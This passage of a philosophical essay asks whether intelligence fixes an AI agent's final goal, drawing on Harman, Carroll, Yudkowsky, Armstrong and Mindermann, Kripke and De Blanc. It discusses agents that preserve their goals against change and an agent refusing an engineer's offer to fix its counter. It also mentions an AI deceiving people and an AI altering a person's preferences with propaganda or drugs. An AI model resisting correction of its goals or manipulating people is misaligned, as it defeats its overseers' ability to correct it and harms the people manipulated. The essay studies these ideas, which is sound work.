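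The philosopher Gilbert Harman used cases like this to argue that a theory of logic is not a theory of reasoning. Logic is about relations between statements, whereas reasoning is something people do over time with limited memory. A rule that people ought to believe whatever follows from their beliefs would be a bad one even if all their beliefs were true. "This wire is iron" implies "this wire is iron or pigs can fly", along with infinitely many other statements not worth thinking about. The shortest proof of some theorem might have more steps than there are protons in the visible universe, and nobody can have a duty to believe a theorem that nobody could derive.

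It can even seem reasonable to hold inconsistent beliefs. A careful historian believes every sentence in her book, because she has checked each one. She also believes that the book contains at least one mistake, because long books almost always do. These beliefs can't all be true, but it would be odd to tell her to abandon any of them.

Some philosophers have answered Harman with weaker rules. One forbids believing the premises of a valid argument while refusing to believe its conclusion. The engineer can obey this rule by dropping a premise. The rule is still too demanding for someone who could never find the proof, but Steinberger (2019), in *Three ways in which logic might be normative*, separates three things people may want from logic: directions for the reasoner, a standard for evaluating beliefs, and grounds for praise or blame. Someone who accepts the axioms and denies the impossibly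 long theorem falls short of the standard, although nobody could have guided her to the theorem or should blame her for missing it.

Defenders of binding goals need more than a rule against inconsistent combinations of goals and actions. Such a rule would forbid a paperclip maximiser from melting down its own paperclips for wire, but would give it no reason to stop wanting paperclips.

### The tortoise who would not infer

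Lewis Carroll, a logician as well as the author of *Alice in Wonderland*, raised a different problem in a short dialogue, *What the Tortoise said to Achilles* (1895). The Tortoise accepts two premises from geometry:

(A) Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.

(B) The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.

It asks Achilles to make it accept the conclusion:

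(Z) The two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

The Tortoise says it does not yet accept that Z follows. Achilles asks it to grant one more statement, (C) "If A and B are true, Z must be true". The Tortoise grants C, has Achilles write it in his notebook, and still does not accept Z. Achilles then asks for (D), "If A and B and C are true, Z must be true". The Tortoise grants that too, and suggests they write down (E), which adds D to the list of conditions. Months later, the narrator finds Achilles still writing in the nearly full notebook.

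Abeles and Moktefi (2017) report that nobody responded in print to Carroll's dialogue during his lifetime, although philosophers now treat it as a classic.

Achilles goes wrong by trying to supply the missing inference as another premise. Suppose a computer file contains the lines "A", "B" and "if A and B, then Z", but no program reads the file. Adding the line "if A and B and the line above, then Z" doesn't make the computer derive Z. That requires a procedure that finds lines of this form and writes down their conclusions, and a computer with that procedure doesn't need the extra lines.

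Z is still true if A and B are. The sides are equal whether or not the Tortoise agrees, and the same would hold for any triangle of that kind. The dialogue bears only on logic's authority. Logic has authority over the Tortoise in the sense that the Tortoise is making a mistake, but nothing Achilles can write in his notebook will cause the Tortoise to correct it.

Yudkowsky applies this to AI in *Created Already in Motion* (2008). He argues that a mind must already be disposed to infer before any argument can affect it, just as no program can run on a rock. There are therefore possible systems that even a proof would not affect. He then extends the point from belief to action. Suppose a mind believes that if a toddler is on the railway tracks, pulling the toddler off is "fuzzle". It sees a toddler on the tracks and correctly infers that pulling the toddler off is fuzzle, but it will do nothing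 unless some part of it turns conclusions about what is fuzzle into actions. Replacing the made-up word with "right" or "good" would not change how the machine works.

A good reply on behalf of logic is that a system that never infers isn't a reasoner at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia explains the idea by comparing traffic laws with the rules of chess. Someone who ignores traffic laws is still driving, but someone who persistently ignores the rules of chess, and doesn't care when others object, is no longer playing chess. Frege wrote that the laws of logic prescribe how one should think "if one is to think at all". Evnine reads Frege as holding that thought can exist only if it conforms at least partly to logic, so every thinker must be somewhat logical. A thinker can still make errors, just as a chess player can make an illegal move by accident and take it back.

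On this view, Yudkowsky is right that no argument would move a rock, but a rock doesn't reason, so it is no exception to logic's authority over reasoners. Some goal might also be necessary to reasoning, and the writer Nick Land claims something like this for the drive to become more intelligent. But the rule "from 'if P then Q' and P, infer Q" is much easier to defend as a condition of thinking. A machine would need something like that rule to work out that it needs wire to make paperclips, but it wouldn't need to reflect on whether paperclips were worth making.

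### Two sentences about paperclips

The four features of logic apply differently to claims about what an agent does and claims about what anyone ought to do.

| | "This agent maximises paperclips" | "Paperclips ought to be maximised" |
|---|---|---|
| True whatever anyone thinks | Yes, if goal realism is right and the agent has the goal | Yes, if there are moral facts and this is one of them |
| Necessary | No, because an engineer could replace the evaluator | Perhaps, if it is a basic moral principle |
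| Applies to every subject | No, it is about one agent | No, although it would apply to every choice |
| Authority over every reasoner | Only over what to believe about the agent | Yes, if it is true and "ought" has no conditions attached |

The claim that an agent's goal is to maximise paperclips can therefore be as objective as a claim about someone's blood type, but it can't be objective in all the ways that logic is. Interpretationists would add that another interpretation might fit the agent equally well, and supporters of the as-if view would say that the modeller chose the goal. A stipulated paperclip maximiser necessarily maximises paperclips, but only by definition, just as bachelors are necessarily unmarried.

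"If you want many paperclips, you ought to buy the machine" may be true, but it matters only to people who want paperclips. A binding goal would need an "ought" that applies to everyone, whatever they want. Almost nobody thinks that maximising paperclips is such a goal. Relieving suffering is a much better candidate, and moral realists, who believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks, often have something like it in mind. They can accept that a paperclip maximiser really does pursue a worthless goal.

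### From mathematics to morality

Some moral realists think that a sufficiently intelligent paperclip maximiser would discover what is worth pursuing and then pursue it. Their argument starts from what such a machine would already have to know.

To take over the world, an AI would need to know a great deal of mathematics. It would also need to know modal facts, which are facts about what is possible or necessary, such as that no bachelor could be married. People discover these facts by reasoning rather than by measurement, and an AI that reasoned well could do the same. If moral facts exist, they seem to be discoverable in the same way, so an AI good at reasoning in general should be able to discover them too. It would realise, for example, that pleasure is worth having and paperclips are not. If it were fully rational, it would then act on what it had learned.

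Human history gives this argument some support. Natural selection favoured minds that helped our ancestors to survive and reproduce, but people have used those minds to prove theorems that are useless for either purpose. A realist can say that people have, in the same way, used them to see that it is irrational to ignore pain that will come on a future Tuesday. Similarly, language models can discuss ethics about as coherently as they discuss other subjects.

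The argument also challenges a familiar defence of the orthogonality thesis, that we can easily imagine a brilliant machine that wants only paperclips. We can just as easily imagine a brilliant machine that is right about everything except evolution, which it denies, but nobody would take this as a reason to expect one. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson makes a related point about an AI that has mastered moral philosophy in order to deceive people. He accepts that it might never use this knowledge to question its instruction to make paperclips, but he denies that this is trivial.

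A common objection to this view is that some clever people care nothing for others. But clever people also disagree about whether the mind is physical, and that doesn't show that a much better reasoner could never settle the question. It might also be impossible to understand why pain is bad without having felt any, in which case a machine with no experiences would lack the evidence.

A more serious difference between mathematics and morality is how a machine would discover its mistakes. A paperclip agent that gets its arithmetic wrong runs out of wire, but one that is wrong about whether paperclips are worth having still makes just as many. A process that improves the agent's planning would therefore tend to correct the first mistake but not the second. Realists can answer that capable reasoners also learn pure mathematics, much of which has no practical use. That is true, but someone proving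 a useless theorem uses the same methods that engineers rely on to design bridges, and can check the proof step by step. It isn't clear what similar methods would let a machine work out what is worth having from facts about wire.

If the machine does learn that paperclips are not worth making, whether it stops depends on how that knowledge affects its choice of plans. The agent with the roll of wire ranks plans by predicted paperclips. A new entry in its world model, "paperclips have no value", changes none of those predictions, so its search still returns the plan to straighten the wire and buy the machine, just as a mind can know what is fuzzle and do nothing about it. The entry may even be useful, because an agent that knows humans regard its goal as worthless can predict that they will try to stop it.

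Realists can reply that such a machine has only learned which words people use. According to motivational internalism, anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is moved at least a little to do it. On this view, someone who says "I know I ought to stop" but feels no inclination to stop hasn't made the judgement. Anscombe's and Quinn's doubts about wanting something with no apparent point have a similar source.

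This reply supports the last step of the argument but weakens an earlier one. If moral knowledge by definition motivates whoever has it, skill at mathematics no longer gives much reason to think that the machine will acquire it. The machine might learn everything about ethics that reasoning can teach and still lack the part that motivates people. If moral knowledge is instead something any good reasoner would acquire, it might not affect what the reasoner does. To predict that the machine will give up paperclips, the realist needs a single kind of knowledge that comes with general intelligence and also changes motivation.

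Logic does have this combination, which makes the comparison appealing. A machine can't become good at planning unless valid arguments affect what it believes, so every capable planner will have the disposition that the Tortoise lacks. But the agent with the roll of wire plans well without any disposition to act on judgements of worth. A realist could reply that intelligence requires more than skill at planning. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, for instance, argue that general intelligence would include the ability to reflect on one's goals. That may be a better use of the word, but it doesn't settle whether anyone could build a machine that plans superbly without that ability.

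### Cups until New Year's Eve

*Terminal goal vs Intelligence* tries to derive a binding goal from planning itself, without assuming any moral facts. It describes an agent that wants cups, knows it will want paperclips from New Year's Eve, and can only choose when to start a paperclip factory. The author expects believers in the orthogonality thesis to say that the agent will wait until the change, since it cares only about cups until then. The author thinks this conflicts with a definition of intelligence as the ability to steer the future towards desired outcomes. Since the agent knows that the desired outcome after the change will be as many paperclips as possible, the author concludes that an intelligent agent would start the factory now.

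One commenter redescribed the agent as having a single goal, to make cups until 2025 and paperclips from then on, and compared this to an order for cups that are green until 2025 and blue afterwards. That description makes the author's answer correct, but it also removes the conflict between goals. The agent prepares for the switch because its present goal gives it a reason to, and its intelligence has not overridden that goal.

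The author objected that nobody can combine all their future goals in this way without knowing what those goals will be. An agent ought to consider that its final goal may change before its actions have their results. The author argued that an agent that ignores this possibility isn't really intelligent, while one that takes it into account is no longer faithful to its goal. The author illustrated the right response with a story about a crowd choosing between five options. A Christian and a Muslim each recommend one on faith. A humanist recommends the one that does most for human well-being, an existentialist tells everyone to choose for themselves, and a nihilist suggests drawing lots. Then a simple man points out that they may learn later which option is best, so they should choose the one that leaves them most free to change their minds.

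The simple man's advice is good for people who believe there is a best option and want to find it. It assumes there is something to discover about which goal is right, so it can't show that there is. An agent whose final goal is to make cups may be unsure how to make them and should then keep its options open for the sake of making cups, but that uncertainty gives it no reason to keep open the option of not caring about cups.

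Another commenter based the objection on the word "desired", arguing that the agent doesn't desire paperclips before New Year's Eve. The author replied that it doesn't hate them either, and that once its goal has changed, it will be better to have some paperclips already than to have none. The commenter answered that this is better from the future perspective but irrelevant from the present one.

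Suppose that starting the factory today would produce 100 paperclips by the time the agent's goal changes from cups to paperclips, and would not affect the number of cups. Judged by the agent's present goal, starting today and waiting both score 0. Judged by its future goal, starting today scores 100 and waiting scores 0. The author is right that the agent loses nothing by starting early, but an agent that cares only about cups has no reason to do so. If starting early meant one fewer cup, it would have a reason to wait.

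The author's conclusion requires a further principle, that agents should serve the goals they are going to have. The philosopher Thomas Nagel offered some support for this principle when he argued that someone who will need to speak Italian in Rome in six weeks has a reason to start learning it today, whether or not they want to now. But Parfit described a case that counts against it. A young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals is going to inherit a large estate, which he means to give to the peasants. He expects to lose his ideals as he grows older, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically, and makes his wife promise never to let him revoke it. Whether or not we admire him, he has planned very intelligently against a goal that he expects to have.

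### Whether reason requires keeping a goal

The nobleman protects his present goal from his future self. Many people who worry about AI expect a superintelligence to do the same, because an agent that stops wanting paperclips will probably make fewer of them. On this view, keeping a goal is instrumentally useful whatever the goal is. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goal.

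Southan and colleagues distinguish means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. People who predict that an AI will protect its goal appeal only to means-rationality, because they want the prediction to hold for any goal. But Southan and colleagues argue that abandoning a goal is not in itself a failure to take the means to any goal the agent has.

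Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take her two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight. She spends the first day working towards her goal by painting, but she doesn't press the button. On the second day she no longer wants the wall to be blue, so when she stops painting she isn't failing to pursue anything she wants. It is hard to say when, if ever, she was irrational.

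Critics answer that she was irrational at the moment she decided not to press the button, because she still wanted a blue wall and knew that she would get one only if she pressed it. Southan and colleagues reply that means-rationality allows agents to set themselves up to fail at a goal they will no longer have when the failure comes. The critics respond that she was irrational because she neglected a necessary means while she still had the end, not because she later failed.

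Much of this disagreement turns on which goal an agent uses to judge its future. Take an agent that will make 10 paperclips today and can choose what it will want tomorrow. It might keep its goal and make 10 more paperclips. It might switch to wanting cakes and make 10 of those. Or it might switch to a goal that counts doing nothing as a million successes. If *V₀* is its present evaluator, *V_t* is whichever evaluator it has on day *t*, and *s_t* is what happens on that day, there are two ways to add up the score:

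Present goal: Σ *V₀*(*s_t*)

Goal at the time: Σ *V_t*(*s_t*)

| What the agent will want tomorrow | Score by its present goal | Score by its goal at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Paperclips | 20 | 20 |
| Cakes | 10 | 20 |
| Nothing in particular | 10 | 1,000,010 |

An agent that judges future outcomes by its present goal will keep that goal. An agent that judges them by whatever goal it has at the time doesn't object to adopting cakes as its goal, but it would much rather stop wanting anything difficult, like the machine that chose to rewrite its evaluator to return a million whatever happened. Southan and colleagues recommend neither formula, since their claim is about what rationality forbids, not what maximises a score. But the table shows why critics find their conclusion strange. If an agent uses its goal to rank its options, an option on which nobody pursues that goal tomorrow will usually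 rank low.

For a paperclip maximiser, the critics are right by definition, because it will keep its goal whenever it expects that giving it up would mean fewer paperclips. Similarly, if the agent with the cups cares about cups made at any time, it has a reason to prevent the change on New Year's Eve, even if its goal doesn't separately tell it to. If it cares only about cups made before midnight, it can let the change happen. Southan and colleagues' argument matters more for agents whose goals are less like a formula. For example, people sometimes stop wanting to learn the piano without having made any mistake, even though they knew that missing lessons would weaken their interest.

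Marian may also have been irrational without going wrong at any particular moment. Andreou (2023) discusses the philosopher Sergio Tenenbaum's idea that someone can be irrational over a period without being irrational at any moment in it. A writer who wants to finish a book can reasonably take any particular afternoon off, but if she takes every afternoon off, she has failed to pursue her goal. Marian's case differs slightly, because she gives up her goal and the writer doesn't. Still, if Tenenbaum is right, the absence of an irrational moment doesn't show that Marian was rational.

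In the draft *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow uses decision theory to reach a more moderate conclusion. He finds that instrumental rationality gives even an agent with randomly selected desires some bias towards keeping those desires, and towards choices that leave more options open later. Because this is a bias and not a requirement, an agent can still change its goals for good instrumental reasons. For example, a paperclip maximiser might agree to want staples if someone offered it a billion paperclips to do so.

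Neither side of this dispute gives much support to the hope that intelligence will lead a machine to a binding goal. If the critics are right, means-rationality, or skill at choosing means, gives a paperclip maximiser a reason to protect the goal it already has. If Southan and colleagues are right, the machine could drop that goal without being irrational, but means-rationality would not determine what it should want instead. A reason to replace paperclips with something better would have to come from ends-rationality, and a machine can be very good at making paperclips without it.

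## Whether anything makes one goal the agent's goal rather than a rival

Calling a machine very good at making paperclips assumes that it is trying to make them. A machine that was trying to avoid making paperclips, but was very bad at it, could make just as many. Sometimes a new situation can distinguish between two rival goals. Showing a network a blue door, for example, can help determine whether it heads for doors or for red things. But Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe rival goals that an observer could not tell apart even by knowing what a system would do in every possible circumstance.

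### A good maximiser and a perfectly bad minimiser

Armstrong and Mindermann study how an AI could learn what people want by watching what they do. Because people make mistakes, the AI has to infer both a reward function *R* and a planner *p*. The reward function scores what the person cares about. The planner turns a reward function into a policy and contains all of the person's skill and biases. A planner and a reward function fit a policy π if *p*(*R*) = π.

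Suppose the agent with the roll of wire can make 3,000 paperclips, 2,000 or none, and always makes 3,000. At least three pairs fit.

| Description | Reward for 3,000, 2,000 and 0 paperclips | What the planner does |
|---|---|---|
| Good maximiser | 3,000, 2,000 and 0 | Picks the plan with the highest reward |
| Perfectly bad minimiser | −3,000, −2,000 and 0 | Picks the plan with the lowest reward |
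| Rule-follower | 0, 0 and 0 | Ignores the reward and follows a fixed rule |

All three descriptions predict the same choice here, and they would still agree if the price of wire doubled or the machine broke down. The zeros for the rule-follower are arbitrary. Its planner ignores the reward, so we could equally say that it wants world peace and makes paperclips anyway. This is how Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function fits any policy. A fourth pair rewards the agent for following its policy, like the trivial utility function that makes a twitching robot a perfect maximiser.

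A helper that chose the wrong pair could do a lot of damage. If it took the agent for a failed paperclip minimiser, it would try to help by melting the paperclips down. Armstrong and Mindermann adapt an earlier theorem to show that no compromise is safe, because whatever the helper does, some reward function that fits the agent's behaviour makes the helper's shortfall at least half the largest possible one.

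### Two minus signs

When several theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't settle which goal an agent has. They measure an object's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

If a planner and a reward function fit a policy, applying the planner to the reward function computes that policy. The shortest program for the policy therefore can't be much longer than the shortest program for any fitting pair. We can describe the rule-follower with the policy's program and a few extra symbols for ignoring the reward, so it is always among the simplest pairs. Two minus signs, one on the reward and one on the planner, turn the good maximiser into the perfectly bad minimiser. Counting the program's running time as well as its length doesn't remove the problem,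 because the rule-follower runs as fast as the policy does.

All this assumes a reasonable programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the good maximiser takes one symbol and every other pair takes a million, but this would build the answer into the language.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the description people would find reasonable is more complex than these odd ones. For a human, it would have to include the exact strength of every bias. In one experiment, people changed how much they would pay for various goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The description would also have to specify which choices are mistakes, but people disagree about that, and some change their minds after hearing an argument.

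These reasons are weaker than the proof about minus signs. A very complex description of a person may still be the shortest way to produce equally complex behaviour. For the wire agent, the shortest program is probably "list the plans, count the paperclips in each and choose the plan with the most". The simplest rule-follower would then have the same program inside its planner, so the two would be almost equally simple.

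The argument may also seem to prove too much. A physicist could describe the universe with laws and a starting state, or with laws that do nothing and a starting state that already lists every event, yet few people conclude that there are no laws of physics. But a physicist can often check which of two such theories better predicts new events. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer can't use that test to find out what the agent wants, because they assume the observer can already predict everything the agent will do.

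### Evidence from inside the agent

A goal realist can answer that the observer has looked at the wrong thing. The evaluator-replacement test can distinguish the good maximiser from a machine that only has a long list of responses, even if they behave alike. If the rule-follower's planner contains a program that counts paperclips, that program passes the test, and calling it part of the planner doesn't change what it does.

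The perfectly bad minimiser needs another answer, because an engineer could find a step in it that returns −3,000 and a search that picks the lowest number. That machine differs from the maximiser only in notation. A score is favourable because the search selects plans that have it, and neither a minus sign nor a reward of 7 means anything by itself. We can understand how a smoker could hate cigarettes and still buy them, because part of what she does works against the rest, as when she throws away at night the cigarettes she bought that morning. Nothing in the minimiser works against making paperclips, so it is hard to say what hating them would consist of.

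Interpretationists can reject the claim that the agent is a bad minimiser without looking inside the agent. Lewis's principle says that desires should give an agent good reasons for its actions, so a desire to avoid paperclips is a terrible interpretation of something that makes them at every opportunity. Armstrong and Mindermann call principles of this kind normative assumptions. They point out that people often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational, so people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone.

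Whether this is a concession depends on the role of the assumptions. If there is a hidden fact about the agent's goal, an observer who assumes rationality is guessing at that fact and might be wrong. On another view, part of what makes something an agent's goal is that it makes sense of what the agent does. The assumption of rationality is then part of what "goal" means, and there is no further fact to guess. This second view is more plausible for the perfectly bad minimiser, since nobody can describe evidence that would reveal it.

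Inspecting an agent's mechanism helps less when the agent is only slightly irrational. Suppose a paperclip-making agent buys wire from every supplier except the cheapest. It may be mistaken about prices, or it may care about something besides paperclips. An engineer could tell which if the agent's world model contained the wrong price, or if its evaluator subtracted points for that supplier's wire. But in a trained network, the same connections might both model the world and evaluate outcomes. "It wants paperclips and has a blind spot" and "it wants paperclips from other suppliers" could then be equally good descriptions of the same mechanism.

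Armstrong and Mindermann discuss a more troubling case, in which an AI changes someone's behaviour with propaganda, drugs or brain surgery. We could say either that the victim now rationally pursues new goals or that she still has her old goals but can no longer act on them. Both descriptions predict everything she does before and after the AI intervenes. Most people would choose the second, but an AI that had to satisfy her preferences might do better by its own measure under the first, because it could give her preferences that are easy to satisfy.

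In their last example, the agent's program does reveal its goal. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a hand that only one unlikely hand could beat. Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls, meaning she matches his bet and they compare cards. Perhaps she wants the money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she is in love with Bob, has inferred from his confidence that he will win, and wants to flatter him by losing. If Alice were a program, we could read it to see whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether it calls when it expects to win or to lose. But McDermott's warning about names applies here as much as to a paperclip counter, so we would first have to establish that a variable labelled as her chance of winning really tracks that chance.

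### Wanting and believing

The two accounts of Alice differ in what she believes as well as in what she wants. If she had seen Bob's cards, her choice would have shown which account was right. Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory allows a subtler way of adjusting beliefs and desires together, so that two accounts can both fit any choice the agent makes.

In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, the agent ranks gambles whose probabilities are given. In Jeffrey's, it only ranks events, according to how good it would be for each one to happen. If two events can't both happen, the value of getting one or the other is an average, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each is:

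V(A or B) = [P(A) × V(A) + P(B) × V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the representation theorem for this theory, and it does not yield a single set of probabilities. In *Probability is real and value is complex*, Demski explains why using an event's probability, P, and a quantity Q, which is P multiplied by the event's value. When two events can't both happen, the P and Q of their combination are the sums of their individual Ps and Qs. Because both quantities add in this way, we can add a multiple of Q to P and the new numbers will still add correctly.

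Let A be the event that a new machine works, and B the event that it fails. Suppose each has a probability of 0.5, and their values are 1 and −1. Then Q is 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. If we keep every Q the same and replace every P with P + Q/2, the probability of A becomes 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75, and its value becomes 0.5/0.75, or 2/3. The probability of B becomes 0.25, and its value becomes −0.5/0.25, or −2. We can use a fair coin to get an event that lies between A and B.

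| Event | Old probability | Old value | New probability | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The machine works | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 2/3 |
| It works, or it fails and the coin lands heads | 0.75 | 1/3 | 0.875 | 2/7 |
| It works or it fails | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The machine fails | 0.5 | −1 | 0.25 | −2 |

Both value columns give the same order of preference. The order would match for any other events too, because every new value equals V/(1 + V/2), which rises whenever V rises, provided that V stays above −2. So if one agent thinks the machine is as likely to fail as to work, and another is fairly confident of success but dreads failure much more, the two agents rank events identically. Watching them learn doesn't distinguish them either, because their rankings continue to match if both update their probabilities in the standard way.

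A commenter on Demski's post compares this to a technique that traders use to price financial contracts. Suppose someone will pay 30p for a ticket that pays £1 if the stock market crashes. She may think a crash has a 30% chance, or she may think it has a 20% chance but that a pound will be worth more to her if she has just lost her savings. Traders work with a "risk-neutral" probability, which combines the chance of a crash with how much a pound would be worth to her in one.

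This exchange cannot turn a paperclip maximiser into a staple maximiser, because it keeps every event in the same order. But it leaves open whether the agent maximises the expected number of paperclips or the expected value of some increasing function of that number. The difference is like that between counting paperclips and taking the square root of the count, except that here a change in belief hides it.

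### Separating the two

One way to separate them is to find out how confident the agent is without inferring it from its preferences. *The Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Confidence* starts with two rankings, one of what an agent prefers and one of what it is more confident of. Under certain conditions, the two rankings together determine a unique probability function. In the example, the first agent is equally confident that the machine will work and that it will fail, while the second is more confident that it will work. An engineer might learn this from the agent's world model, or by asking the agent, if its answers are reliable.

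*Subjective naturalism in decision theory* mentions the same solution and another, which is to assume that utility has no limit. In the example, an event with a value of −3 would get a new probability of P − 1.5P, which is less than zero, so the second description is possible only if nothing is that bad. If outcomes can be both better and worse without limit, every such exchange gives some event a negative probability. A paperclip maximiser might not meet this condition, because it can't have fewer than zero paperclips, even if there may be no limit to how many it can have.

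Bets offer an easier test only if we assume that the prize is worth the same to the agent whichever outcome occurs. *A Unified Bayesian Decision Theory* (Bradley 2006) builds a theory on preferences that include conditional prospects, such as getting a roll of wire if the machine fails. If the wire is worth the same either way, an agent that would rather have it if the machine works than if it fails presumably thinks success more likely. Suppose the wire adds 0.5 to the old value of both events. After the exchange, it adds about 0.19 to the value of success and 1.33 to the value of failure, which is seven times as much. The second agent can therefore be indifferent between the bets even though it thinks success three times as likely.

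Demski's example makes the alternative descriptions look strange. A traveller has to go left or right. In one possible world, the left path leads to a golden city and the right path to bandits. In the other, the left path leads to a swamp and the right path to a pleasant village. The traveller thinks both worlds equally likely and goes left, because the city is worth more than the village. Demski then redescribes the traveller by exchanging some probability for value. Under the new description, the traveller still goes left, but regards going left as evidence that the golden city isn't there. A sane traveller knows that the choice of path doesn't affect where the city is. If we require beliefs to respect that, we can reject the new description.

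Demski replies that Savage's axioms exclude such exchanges, but only by "cheating". He concludes that it can be practical to think of an agent as having an expected value for everything without having a utility function. Joyce (1999) draws nearly the opposite lesson from Bolker's theorem. He thinks it is a mistake to try to understand practical reason by reducing the laws of rational belief to other laws. If Joyce is right, we should expect that an agent's preferences alone don't settle its beliefs, because beliefs should also depend on evidence. An agent that knows that half of all such machines have failed ought to think this one has an even chance of failing, whatever it hopes for.

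### What counts as a paperclip

Even if we knew exactly how an agent plans and what it believes, "it wants paperclips" would leave open what counts as a paperclip. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, asks whether staples count, or C-clamps, or paperclips so flimsy they would snap if used. He also asks about paperclips 20 nanometres long, which are far too small to hold paper, and paperclips in a simulated world.

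These differences in what counts as a paperclip matter more to a powerful agent than to a weak one. The steel in one ordinary paperclip, which is about 33 millimetres long, would make more than four billion billion copies shrunk in proportion to 20 nanometres. An agent that counts those as paperclips would have no reason to make ordinary ones. If a paperclip must have some chance of holding paper, the agent will need to leave some paper, and perhaps some people to use it, which Petersen remarks would make it considerably less threatening. Giving the agent a sample and telling it to make more things like this one doesn't solve the problem, since the agent would still have to know whether "like" covers the sample's history or the dust on its surface.

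Petersen infers that nobody could program such a goal in full, and that a superintelligence would have to learn what its goal is. This raises an old difficulty, which he traces to David Hume. If an agent revises its final goal because the goal falls short of some standard, that standard seems to have been its real final goal all along. If it revises the goal for no reason, it hasn't learned anything. Petersen's solution is to use coherence among everything the agent believes and wants as the standard, since coherence is too formal to be a goal itself. A goal that both requires and prohibits paperclips under 20 nanometres would be incoherent, and so would aiming to make them from a material that the agent believes doesn't exist.

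Requiring a goal to be coherent rules out some candidates but rarely leaves only one. A goal of maximising paperclips could coherently count everything over 20 nanometres, or only things over a centimetre. An agent could arrive at either version by making the same vague instruction precise, and might settle on one only because it considered that one first.

A goal realist can add that many of Petersen's questions already have answers if the agent has a working evaluator. An engineer can give the evaluator a description of a tiny paperclip and read the score. The score may surprise the designers, but it will guide the agent. This method fails only when the agent's model of the world cannot describe the case, which leaves nothing to give the evaluator.

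### A counter that starts again at zero

The philosopher Saul Kripke raised a more general doubt in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). In his example, someone who has only ever added numbers smaller than 57 is asked for 68 + 57 and says 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant "quus", an operation that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. On that reading, she should have said 5. Her past answers fit both operations. If she remembers telling herself to count on from the first number, the sceptic asks what she meant by "count". Her dispositions don't settle which operation she meant either, since she is disposed to make mistakes with long sums, and some numbers are too long for her to take in.

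We can build a paperclip agent that raises the same doubt. Its evaluator stores the number of paperclips in 32 bits, so the count returns to zero after 4,294,967,295. Once the agent has 4,294,967,295 paperclips, it refuses to make another. It may want as many paperclips as possible and have a faulty counter, or it may want exactly that many.

To test this, suppose an engineer offers to widen the counter, and the agent predicts that it would then go on to make five billion paperclips. Its present evaluator scores that outcome at 705,032,704, which is less than it already has, so it refuses. An agent that wanted as many paperclips as possible and understood the fault would have accepted. A goal realist can therefore say that this agent's goal includes the limit, although its designers never intended one.

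Kripke rejected appeals to machines because real machines jam and melt. To say which program a machine follows, we have to decide which of its movements count as breakdowns. He thought this depends on the designer's intentions, which the sceptic can also question. This is the problem Armstrong and Mindermann raise about rewards, applied to the content of a rule. In both cases, an observer has to separate what a system aims at from the ways it falls short.

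Simplicity is more useful against quus than it was against the bad minimiser. Defining quus in terms of plus takes extra words, whereas the minimiser adds only two minus signs. Lewis similarly suggested that some meanings are better candidates than others because they pick out more natural properties. A sceptic can reply with a language in which "quus" is the basic word and "plus" needs the long definition. But nobody has to accept that language as equally good, and one reason not to is that an ordinary physical counter would need an extra part to treat 57 as special.

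No counter can store every number, however, so there may be no fact about which of two quantities of paperclips the agent would prefer if both are too large for it to represent. Kripke's solution, offered on Wittgenstein's behalf, appeals to a community whose members check one another's sums. Applied to machines, this solution would let an agent's users decide what counts as an error, which is closer to interpretationism than to goal realism.

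### When the agent learns that its world is different

An agent that adopts a better model of the world may be able to represent things it couldn't before, and its old goal may then no longer apply. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (De Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an agent that has learned classical physics and wants to keep a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, where atoms are not basic, and its new model may not include them at all.

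The agent could avoid the problem if its goal concerned only its own sensor readings, which it will keep receiving whatever it believes about the world. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about changes in the world, and an agent that cares only about its readings may tamper with its sensors. He proposes translating the goal instead.

Suppose that the agent's old model and its new one each contain a finite number of states. De Blanc looks for a map φ that gives, for each new state *s*, the probability that it corresponds to each old state *t*. The value of a new state is then an average over the old ones:

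U_new(*s*) = Σ φ(*t* | *s*) × U_old(*t*)

To find φ, he also uses a second map, from the old states to the new ones. A computer adjusts both maps so that, after translation, the two models' predictions match as closely as possible. For example, it translates a new state into the old model, predicts there what will happen if the agent moves left, translates the result back, and compares it with the new model's prediction. It does the same in the other direction, and also compares what each model predicts the agent will see. The best pair of maps has the smallest total mismatch, regardless of what the programmers named the states.

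De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four squares. The agent can move left or right, can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and wants to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. The best maps match each end of the old corridor with the same end of the new one. The new middle square corresponds to the old second and third squares with a probability of about a half each. The agent still values only the right end, which seems correct.

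Selecting the last square seems less obviously correct on reflection. The old goal square was both the last one and the fourth from the left, but in the longer corridor these are different squares. De Blanc concedes that someone could defend the fourth, at a stretch. His method selects the last square because the agent can see when it has reached an end. If the agent's goal had been to stand in the second square, the method would have given the new second square a value of 1 and the middle square a value of about 0.5. Nothing in the original goal implies that the middle square is worth half as much. That number comes from a decision to match states by their role in prediction and to average where the match is uncertain.

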